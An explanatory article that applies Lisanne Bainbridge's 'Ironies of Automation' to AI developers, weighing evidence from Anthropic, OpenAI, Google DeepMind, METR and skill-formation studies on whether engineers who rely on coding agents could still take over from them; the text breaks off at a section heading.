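# Ironies of automation at AI developers: whether engineers who rely on AI agents could still take over from them

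## Bainbridge's argument: automation erodes the skills needed when it fails

An irony of automation occurs when automating a process produces the opposite of what the people who automated it intended. The idea comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on process industries such as power generation, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Its best-known claim is that when a machine takes over people's routine work, they lose the practice that kept them good at it, so they are rusty when the machine fails and they have to step in. The same worry now applies to AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their engineers have handed much of their own programming to AI systems. If those systems broke down or somebody switched them off, the engineers would have to take the work back, and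 it is unclear how well they could.

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote her paper four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in the United States, which investigators blamed partly on operator error. Managers, designers and regulators responded by calling for human operators to be removed from such systems altogether, as Strauch recounts in a 2017 tribute, also titled *Ironies of Automation*. Bainbridge thought removing them would make matters worse. Her five-page paper contains no experiment of her own. She argued from other people's studies and her knowledge of control rooms, and gave no figures for how fast skills fade or how often out-of-practice operators do harm. Researchers who study how people work with machines have still cited it heavily. *Automation, artificial intelligence and robotics*, an editorial for the paper's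 fortieth anniversary, counted 2,826 citations on Google Scholar.

### The two jobs automation leaves to people

Bainbridge started with designers who think operators are unreliable and inefficient, and so want to get rid of them. But designers make mistakes too, and their mistakes can become a major source of trouble in the plant. They can also automate only what they know how to automate, so the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks to which nobody may have given much thought.

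Most of that remainder consists of two jobs, monitoring and takeover. Operators watch the automatic system to check that it works correctly, and when it goes wrong, they do its work themselves or call somebody more experienced.

Bainbridge thought parts of monitoring were humanly impossible. Studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it, so monitoring has to rely on an automatic alarm. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working, and operators will not watch closely for that if the equipment has worked well for a long time. A classic way of keeping them attentive is to make them write a log, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what the numbers are. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault, because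 it keeps compensating for the change and nobody sees a trend until the change is too big to control.

A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". If the machine weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the person cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. And if the company bought the machine because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear on what grounds a human should overrule it.

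Takeover is hard mostly because operators have to step in when something is wrong and the process probably needs unusual handling. They ought to be more skilled and less busy than average at that point, but automation tends to leave them less skilled and busier. Calling a supervisor does not help if the supervisor has not been practising either.

Operators seem to feel this themselves. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to keep operators from switching the process to manual. This is only an anecdote, but it fits her description of the job as both boring and very responsible, with no opportunity to acquire or maintain the skills that the responsibility requires.

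### What the operator loses

Experienced operators can bring a plant's temperature, for example, smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while inexperienced ones repeatedly overshoot and correct, so the temperature swings around the target. Experienced operators have a feel for how much to adjust and when, and Bainbridge wrote that this feel in particular deteriorates without use. A veteran who has spent years watching an automatic controller may therefore handle the plant like a beginner, waiting to see the result of each adjustment before making the next. If a reading then looks odd, the operator will struggle to tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was misjudged. Correcting misjudged adjustments also adds to the workload when the operator is already busy.

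Later research suggests that automation erodes some skills more than others. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, who found that airline pilots relying on cockpit automation keep their manual control better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. This offers little reassurance about software engineers, whose work depends almost entirely on thinking skills.

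Bainbridge argues that thinking skills depend partly on long-term knowledge of how the process behaves. Operators in an unusual situation have to invent a strategy, and they can do that only if they understand the plant. People who only monitor the machine have trouble with this for two reasons. They can recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on whether their actions worked. Classroom teaching without practical exercises is a poor substitute, because students have no framework for making sense of the material and forget most of it.

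When a machine does the work, operators may lose skills they once had, which is called skill fade. New operators may never acquire those skills, because skill formation, the first learning of an ability, requires use and feedback. Bainbridge mentioned a concern, without offering data, that the automated systems of her day were monitored by former manual operators and were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. If the concern is sound, an automated plant's early record is a poor guide to its later safety, because the people who helped produce that record will retire.

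Operators also need current-state knowledge, an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing, which Bainbridge called working storage. It consists of the predictions and decisions they have already worked out from the readings, rather than the raw readings. Building this up takes time. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over from an automatic controller in an emergency does not have that time, and has to act on minimum information until they can check and think. Training can do little about this, because a simulator may keep an operator's manual skills and judgement in practice but cannot show what the real plant was doing in the hours before the takeover.

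Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, which she called perhaps the final irony. A plant that rarely needs its operators gives them almost no experience in controlling it, unlike one whose alarms go off all day. Her suggested remedies included a period of manual control in every shift and practice on simulators. A company that has just paid for a very reliable machine may not see why it should pay for these too.

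### Air France 447

Strauch, who had worked at the US National Transportation Safety Board, matched the paper's predictions with accidents at sea, in the air and on an oil pipeline. In one of them, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The official account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation safety investigators.

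The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet on autopilot. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. At 2:10:05 a.m. Universal Time, the airspeed readings went wrong, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure speed, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up and moved the stick hard from side to side, which prolonged the rolling he was trying to stop. In less than a minute, the aircraft had left the range of speeds and heights at which it could fly. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28. After the autopilot disconnected, the false readings had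 lasted only 29 seconds on the left-hand speed display and at most 61 seconds on the right.

The overcorrected rolling is close to what Bainbridge had described in the control room, and so is what happened to the captain. He had nearly 11,000 flying hours, but when he came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, he did not identify the stall either. His experience could not make up for not knowing the current state of the flight. BEA's investigators noted that he had not lived through the sequence of events and would have had to question the copilots about it, which there was no time to do.

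The accident fits skill fade less well, because the copilots had barely had the chance to form the skill in question. They had never had in-flight training at high altitude, either in handling the aircraft manually or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and BEA remarked that manual flying at such heights did not exist in ordinary practice. Lack of training was also not the only cause. No cockpit message clearly indicated that the computers had detected inconsistent airspeeds. Guidance bars on the display may have encouraged the copilot to keep the nose up. Later in the descent, the stall warning went silent whenever the measured speed was very low and came back when he lowered the nose, so the correct movement set off the alarm. The accident can illustrate the mechanism in the 1983 paper, but it had too many causes to show how much that mechanism mattered.

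Responsibility for the crash is still in dispute. In May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, reversing a 2023 acquittal. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the judges found Air France guilty of failing to provide pilot training and did not blame the pilots. Both companies said they would appeal, as AP reported in *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026). The judges' reasoning agrees with Bainbridge's on at least one point, that whether people can take over depends a good deal on what their employer did long before the emergency.

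### The argument restated for AI developers

Applying the argument about control rooms to software requires two definitions. A codebase is all of a system's source code, with its tests and configuration. Maintenance is work that keeps existing code running, such as fixing faults and updating components, as opposed to adding features. The international standard described in IEEE's *Software maintenance* uses a broader definition that also includes improvements users request. Maintenance is a large part of software engineers' work. IEEE Computer Society's *What is Software Maintenance?* reports that, under the broader definition, it commonly accounts for more than half of a piece of software's lifetime cost.

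An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a command line, with little human input. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) contrasts agents with tools such as autocomplete, which helps a person who is writing the code. An agent starts from a statement of what somebody wants, plans and does the work, and returns a result for review, so the engineer becomes a supervisor.

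In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents. They argue that long use of AI systems wears down the abilities needed to oversee them. They describe the evidence on agents as still emerging, but report that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's next step develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve, much as control-room operators copied numbers into a log without noticing them.

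For an AI developer the argument runs like this:

1. Agents do the routine work of writing and maintaining the developer's codebase.
2. Engineers who no longer practise that work lose their skill at it, and knowledge of the new systems that agents build never forms.
3. The agents may fail, or the developer's staff may lose the use of them (a withdrawal) through an outage, a company decision or a government order.
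4. Staff must then take over, and the work they face is harder than the routine they gave up.
5. So the developer's manual capacity, meaning what its staff could do without agents, is weakest when the developer needs it.

The last line is the conclusion drawn from the first four, which are empirical claims. Any of the four could be false, and the following sections test them.

Skill fade and skill formation need separate evidence. An engineer who wrote code for ten years before agents arrived may lose some of that skill. A recent graduate may never have learned to do the work at all, a possibility Mitchell and colleagues raise for people who use agents on tasks that are new to them. So even if a company finds that its veterans could still take over from agents, it will know little about whether its remaining engineers could do so after the veterans leave.

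The claim that taking over is harder than routine work depends heavily on how much time people have. Operators in a plant or a cockpit may have only minutes or seconds. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure, and a good deal of programming is done that way. Taking over would therefore be easier if an AI developer could stop its systems while engineers read the code than if it had to keep them running, as a crew must keep an aircraft in the air. Bainbridge also assumed that automated systems would always involve people substantially. Human takeover would matter less if other agents could repair whatever the first ones broke, but that wouldn't help if all the agents were withdrawn.

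Other differences between a plant and a codebase make the developer's position worse. In the arrangement Bainbridge examined, automatic equipment controlled the process and people diagnosed its faults. An agent that writes code can also look for the bugs in it, so engineers may lose practice at diagnosis as well. Endsley argues in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) that the old warnings still apply to AI, and that AI brings new difficulties because it takes on cognitive tasks, including that people struggle to understand the AI itself. Agents can also keep rewriting a codebase, whereas a plant stays much the same from month to month. An engineer who has forgotten nothing can therefore still come back to a system that nobody on the staff has ever worked on.

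## How much of their own work AI developers have handed to agents

AI developers have published many figures on how much routine coding and maintenance they have handed to agents, but the figures are hard to compare. Anthropic counts how much code its model Claude wrote, OpenAI estimates how often an agent finishes a task unaided, and Google reports the share of its new code that AI generated. None of these figures measures how well staff could manage without agents.

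### Use, reliance and dependence

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to repair a fault in a program, and the agent writes all forty lines of the repair. The agent wrote the code whether the engineer had already explained exactly how to fix the fault or had only reported that the tests were failing. In the second case, one could also say that the agent led the work, since it worked out what to do. Even then, the company might have been able to do the work without the agent, since the engineer might have managed the repair in an afternoon.

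An AI developer uses agents if they do some of its work. It relies on them if its staff have stopped doing that work themselves and plan on the agents doing it. It depends on them if its staff could no longer do the work without agents, or could do it only much more slowly or much worse.

Bainbridge's argument starts from heavy reliance on automation, because an engineer who gives an agent one job in three still gets plenty of practice. The argument is meant to show that heavy reliance leads to dependence. Someone who cites the share of code written by AI as proof that a company cannot do without AI has skipped the steps between reliance and dependence.

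### Anthropic's code

Anthropic said in its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. Between July and September, average code contributed per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 figure. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic does not define a "contribution", which could be a line, a change or a bundle of changes. The company also does not state how much of Claude's code goes into use without people editing it.

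When Anthropic launched its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that engineers merged into the production codebase (the code the company runs). By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder reported in June that Anthropic's leadership already put the share above 90% if scripts and experimental code were included, so the later rise to 90% may partly reflect a different way of counting.

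The growth in code per engineer is harder to interpret. Anthropic put it at eight times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, discussed why eight times the code need not mean eight times the research. Engineers also do other work, such as deciding what to build and interpreting experiments. If each piece of code needs a fixed amount of this other work, faster coding can raise output only so far. An engineer who spent half the week on other work could at most double their output, even if coding took no time. By the same reasoning, a 45-fold increase in output would be possible only if other work took less than an hour of a 40-hour week in 2024.

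That is not believable, so engineers must be getting agents to write code they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as extra tests or several versions of an experiment when one would have done. They could presumably do without some of it. Anthropic's view of its overall speed was also much more modest than its code figures. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the company's August 2026 risk report, which said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that the company did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast.

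Engineers' accounts of what they have stopped doing are better evidence of reliance. Boris Cherny, who leads work on Claude Code, wrote in January 2026 that Claude had written all his code for more than two months and that he did not "even make small edits by hand" (Fortune, 2026). Small edits are the easiest practice to keep up. He had submitted 22 changes the previous day and 27 the day before that. Another Anthropic engineer had not written any code for about five months. These are only two people, and Cherny was praising a product he is paid to build. But Anthropic says its engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line, so the two are probably extreme cases of a common pattern.

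In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Deciding who led a piece of work takes more judgement than counting code, so the 26% is less certain than the 90% figure for code. Even so, the large gap between the two suggests that people still chose the direction of most work for which Claude wrote the code.

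The figure for Claude leading research may not stay low. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes this projection (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI). The projection rests on only a few months of data, but a rise from 1% to 26% in half a year makes it hard to dismiss.

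### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR's researchers unusually close access to this work from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and the results of internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 staff. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

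In return, Anthropic could redact anything, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up risked showing other developers how to go faster.

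METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The published evidence comes mainly from an index that combines many test scores. The scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of that number, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes.

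The estimate may be too high. METR acknowledged that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. According to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, AI contributed less than METR thought.

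Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers. In informal polls on the company's Slack, people who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and a productivity gain for one person is not an equal gain for the company. A researcher who can prepare twelve experiments in the time that one used to take still has to wait for computers to run them, and somebody still has to choose which results to act on. METR (2026) had made similar complaints in May about a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, criticising its sample size and the coarseness and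 framing of its questions. It also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

The polls may still be useful evidence of what staff believe. An engineer who thinks an agent makes them twelve times as productive has little reason to spend an afternoon coding by hand to stay in practice, even if the true figure is two.

Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and much less through fully autonomous contributions. METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. McCandlish summarised the finding by saying that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This part of the assessment seems to rely heavily on staff interviews, but it is consistent with Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about a quarter of the work.

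### Which tasks OpenAI's agents can finish

OpenAI's November 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates how often its agents complete research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over.

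The averages don't show the large differences between kinds of work. The rates for technical questions and building environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a summary by the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
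| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

A training run is the long computation in which a model learns, and monitoring it means checking for problems. Inference and serving code runs the finished model and delivers its answers to users.

OpenAI's 25% success rate and Anthropic's figure of over 90% of code written by AI measure different things, though some of the gap may also reflect differences between the companies. If an agent wrote every line of a serving program but an engineer had to step in twice to correct it, the agent's share of the code would be 100% by Anthropic's kind of count, but OpenAI would not count the task as completed by the agent on its own.

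OpenAI found in its September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. Agents can also produce work that looks finished but contains mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

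So reliance is probably uneven too. People stop doing a job themselves when they can trust a machine to do it, and OpenAI's staff can trust agents far more to monitor training runs than to write serving code. When an agent fails at serving code, as it does about three times in four, an engineer has to find and fix the fault, which is good practice at the difficult part of the job. A researcher whose agent successfully monitors a training run gets no practice. If Bainbridge is right, OpenAI's staff will lose the skill of monitoring training runs before that of writing serving code.

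A success rate alone does not show that people have stopped doing the work, since they might still watch a run that an agent is also watching. But OpenAI's September report found that researchers' use of agents for technical help and monitoring runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in the table, increased notably between January and August. Researchers were also making fewer requests in one of the main channels for getting help from other teams, and one team had stopped holding its troubleshooting sessions. High-level planning remained a minimal part of what agents did. These findings fit the prediction, though OpenAI has not reported testing whether anyone has become worse at monitoring.

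Bainbridge thought people were bad at monitoring, so it is sensible to hand the job to an agent. But a person who follows a run from day to day also builds up current-state knowledge of it, and a researcher who hands over the monitoring loses that knowledge. The operators in the plants Bainbridge described still had the job of monitoring. If an agent has watched a run for three weeks and then meets something it cannot interpret, the researcher it calls will be in much the same position as the captain of Air France 447 when he came back to the cockpit.

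The gap in agents' performance between kinds of work may also close. If agents improve at serving code as quickly as they did at two-to-four-hour tasks in general, engineers will soon have fewer agent failures to learn from in serving code too.

### What Google has disclosed

Google's main figure covers the whole company, not just Google DeepMind. AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Singh's *75% of all new code at Google is AI-generated, Sundar Pichai says* quotes Pichai, Google's chief executive, describing the 75% as "AI-generated and approved by engineers". These figures measure AI use without separating the work of an agent that built a whole feature from that of an autocomplete tool that finished an engineer's line. Autocomplete probably accounts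 for much of the early figures. Pichai described the move to autonomous agents as only now under way.

Descriptions of how Google DeepMind uses agents include few numbers. Its head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in November 2026 that agents directly control part of the computing power set aside for Gemini, the company's main model, and run experiments with it. In some parts of the research process, they test hypotheses, train trial models and evaluate the results, according to GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026). The blog doesn't specify the agents' share of the computing power but reports that it is meant to grow. Kavukcuoglu also said that human oversight would remain essential, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. Manish Gupta, a senior director at the company, told Abrar (2026), in *Indians involved in solving world's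 toughest problems*, that its teams also use agents to find gaps in Gemini's abilities, curate data and verify improvements.

The closest comparison to OpenAI's success rates is a chart that Google DeepMind released with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam, who is sceptical of forecasts of very rapid progress, reads it as showing that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes. Naam's equivalent figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, after an adjustment in the agents' favour for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools. Agents fail more often as tasks get longer, so these figures are consistent with OpenAI's 46% on much longer tasks. They suggest that engineers can hand over only quite small pieces of work if they want to leave an agent alone and be fairly sure of the result. That should keep engineers in practice for now, at least at noticing and correcting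 agents' mistakes.

Google DeepMind may also rely partly on another company's agents. The Decoder, citing Business Insider, reported in April that some DeepMind employees were allowed to use Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic, a rival, could cut off their access.

### Evidence of dependence

OpenAI came closest to asking about dependence when it asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. In another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024.

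These answers show how highly staff value agents. A researcher on a team of ten who would give up four colleagues to keep the agents evidently thinks the agents do more than those four. But the question was hypothetical, and the answers don't show how well all ten would work without agents.

Spending figures have the same limitation. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days for each researcher every day. At Anthropic, the monthly value of internal Claude use, at the prices customers pay, overtook personnel costs (excluding pay in shares) in April 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The companies clearly rely on agents in their daily work, but an hour of an agent's time need not replace an hour of a person's,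 so these figures don't show how many extra engineers a company would need without agents.

When METR (2026) tried in February to update its research on how much AI speeds up software developers, a growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to do any work without AI. METR thought this probably made its estimate of the speed-up too low. The refusals show a strong preference, and perhaps the start of a habit, but these developers may still be able to work without AI.

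METR's assessment of Anthropic provides a basis for a rough guess at how much the company would slow down without AI. If its models improve at twice the old pace, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, losing AI would cut progress to about 1.2 times the old pace, or 60% of the present one. That would be a serious setback for a company in a race, but hardly a collapse. This estimate holds only if Anthropic's engineers can still work without agents as well as they did before they handed the work over.

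## Whether engineers lose the skill of writing and debugging code

The evidence that AI keeps people from learning to write and debug code is stronger than the evidence that it makes experienced engineers forget how. A randomised trial found that AI impaired skill formation, though it covered only a single hour of learning. The evidence that software engineers lose skills they already have is mostly self-reported, and the measurements of such loss come from medicine and aviation.

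### A trial with an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 developers to learn Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once, such as waiting for one reply while it handles another request. None of the participants had used Trio, but all had more than a year's experience of Python and used it at least weekly, and more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

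Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs. One was a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the other retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. A random half also had a chat assistant that could see their code and write complete, correct answers on request. It ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. The quiz tested whether they could find errors in code that used the Trio library, work out what such code did and understand the ideas behind the library, but it did not ask them to write code.

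The group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either gap is large for half an hour's work. The average person with AI did worse than roughly three-quarters of the people without it, and if the assistant had no effect, a gap that large would appear in only about one in a hundred such trials. People with AI were not significantly faster, although all of them finished both programs and four of the 26 without AI did not.

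Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research as part of an Anthropic fellowship. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, points out that findings like this go against the commercial interests of the companies that publish them, which makes the findings somewhat easier to believe.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is less reliable than the overall result, but they offer a plausible explanation. The median participant without AI ran into three errors and had to fix them alone, while the median participant with AI ran into only one. Some of the errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so people who corrected them learned material that was later on the quiz. An assistant that gets the code right the first time removes most of the feedback that Bainbridge thought people need to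 learn.

In an early trial run of Shen and Tamkin's study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it. About a quarter of participants in the next run still broke the rule despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin had to move to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings.

### Six ways of using the assistant

The participants who had AI averaged 50%, but their results varied widely. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted these participants into six groups by how they had used the assistant.

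| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the code writing | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
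| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

People who used the assistant for debugging scored lowest and were also the slowest. Like the people who handed over everything, the two highest scorers let the assistant write their code, but they then asked it how the code worked. Retyping the assistant's code seems to have mattered little, since participants who did so scored about the same as those who pasted it in.

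The trial does not establish that an AI developer could protect its engineers' skills by telling them to ask more questions. It randomly assigned who had the assistant, but participants chose how to use it, and a curious or capable programmer may both ask more questions and do better on quizzes. The groups for each pattern of use were also tiny. The best group had two people, so a single different participant could have changed its average a lot.

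### From one library to a career

The quiz measured what participants knew about Trio immediately after their first session with it. Someone who scored 39% was presumably still a competent Python programmer and could have read the Trio manual later. Shen and Tamkin did not retest anyone, so it is unclear whether the gap lasted. They also told participants to work as fast as they could and paid them a flat $150. Someone who expected to maintain a Trio program for two years would have had more reason to learn it, though an engineer with a deadline may feel much the same pressure to hurry.

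The assistant was also far behind what engineers at AI developers use now. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because they require even less participation. This seems likely, since a person using a chat assistant has to put the problem into words, while an agent can find the problem by itself. Some participants spent minutes writing a single question, rereading the instructions as they wrote. A better model can also give better explanations, but engineers have to ask for them.

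Extending the finding from one library to a whole career requires assuming that the losses add up. Engineers become good at debugging by meeting thousands of puzzling errors in tools they only half know, so if they learn less each time, they should end up less skilled. This inference is reasonable but hard to confirm outside an experiment. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds that cohorts of elite programmers differ in how they practise, in a pattern consistent with AI use, but it cannot establish that AI caused the difference. In a pilot analysis for *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), students scored much higher on assignments for which they could use AI than in supervised exams without it. But exams differ from assignments in other ways, such as format and stakes, so AI may not explain the gap.

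There is a counter-example from medicine. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the work of six endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera. Those who had trained with AI that points out possible growths later did better working independently than those who had trained conventionally. Six doctors are very few, but the result is not surprising. Trainees still have to look at each spot the AI marks and decide what it is, which teaches them what to look for, whereas a programmer who pastes in a finished program skips that practice.

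If beginners do learn less, a company will notice only when it needs new senior engineers. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of developers' online discussions, quotes a commenter who called this a "Catch-22": using AI well takes experience, but engineers got that experience by working without AI. A rich AI developer can hire experienced people from elsewhere, so *Vibe Coding* overstates the risk to any single developer when it says that companies which stop hiring junior developers will have no senior ones in five to ten years. But a developer can't rely on hiring from elsewhere forever if other companies have also stopped training engineers.

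### What Anthropic's engineers think is happening to them

The best-known account of skill fade at an AI developer is Anthropic's (2025) study of its own staff. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from February and August of that year.

On average, staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive. Debugging was the most common daily use, and 55% of respondents asked Claude for help with it every day. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. The transcripts show that Claude needed less steering over time. The longest run of actions it took without human input rose from an average of about 10 per transcript in February to about 21 in August.

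Some Anthropic staff raised the problem that supervising Claude takes coding skill, which relying on Claude may wear away. Anthropic called this the "paradox of supervision". One interviewee worried much more about losing the ability to use AI safely than about losing the ability to code alone. A security engineer described a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way" and that only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem. Skill loss could therefore harm a company even if its engineers never had to take over from its agents.

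Several engineers described how using AI deprives them of practice. Someone who tracks down a difficult bug by hand reads a lot of code and documentation unrelated to the bug, and learns more about how the system works along the way. Claude goes straight to the bug, so the engineer doesn't learn these things. Another engineer used to explore all the settings of a new tool, but now asked AI how to use it and could no longer recall the details when talking to colleagues. In both cases the engineer fails to learn something new, so AI use can keep even veterans from forming skills. A senior engineer felt fairly safe because they had learned to program "the hard way" and usually knew what the answer should look like, but thought a beginner would need a lot of deliberate effort to keep improving.

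Other engineers were unconcerned. One had lost only minor skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code very well. Another thought that trying out ideas faster had sped up their learning. A third said they were definitely getting worse as a software engineer, but that "those skills could come back if they ever needed to". A fourth doubted that anyone would need to code in the old way again. A few deliberately did some tasks without Claude to maintain their skills.

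Anthropic asked its employees whether they thought their coding had got worse, but did not test whether it had. Their answers were not anonymous. People often misjudge such things, and Anthropic itself cited METR's finding that experienced developers had overestimated how much AI sped them up. The engineer who claimed to still be able to write critical code may have been right, but people who rarely code by hand have few chances to find out that they have become bad at it.

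The study also describes an early stage of reliance, when the best available models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 and engineers kept most design work and anything conceptually difficult for themselves. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, so engineers get much less practice at writing it than those interviewed for the study did. If lack of practice causes skills to fade, they should have faded further by now, but a survey from 2025 cannot show how much.

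Engineers do practise other skills. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional engineers twice, six months apart, and 95 people answered both times. It proposes the name "supervisory engineering work" for directing AI, evaluating what it produces and correcting it. This study also measured perceptions. But if engineers spend their days reading agents' code, they may well stay good at reading code. That would fit the trial with Trio, in which people with AI fell behind least on the code-reading questions. It is less clear that reading code keeps them good at debugging.

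### Endoscopists who had got used to AI

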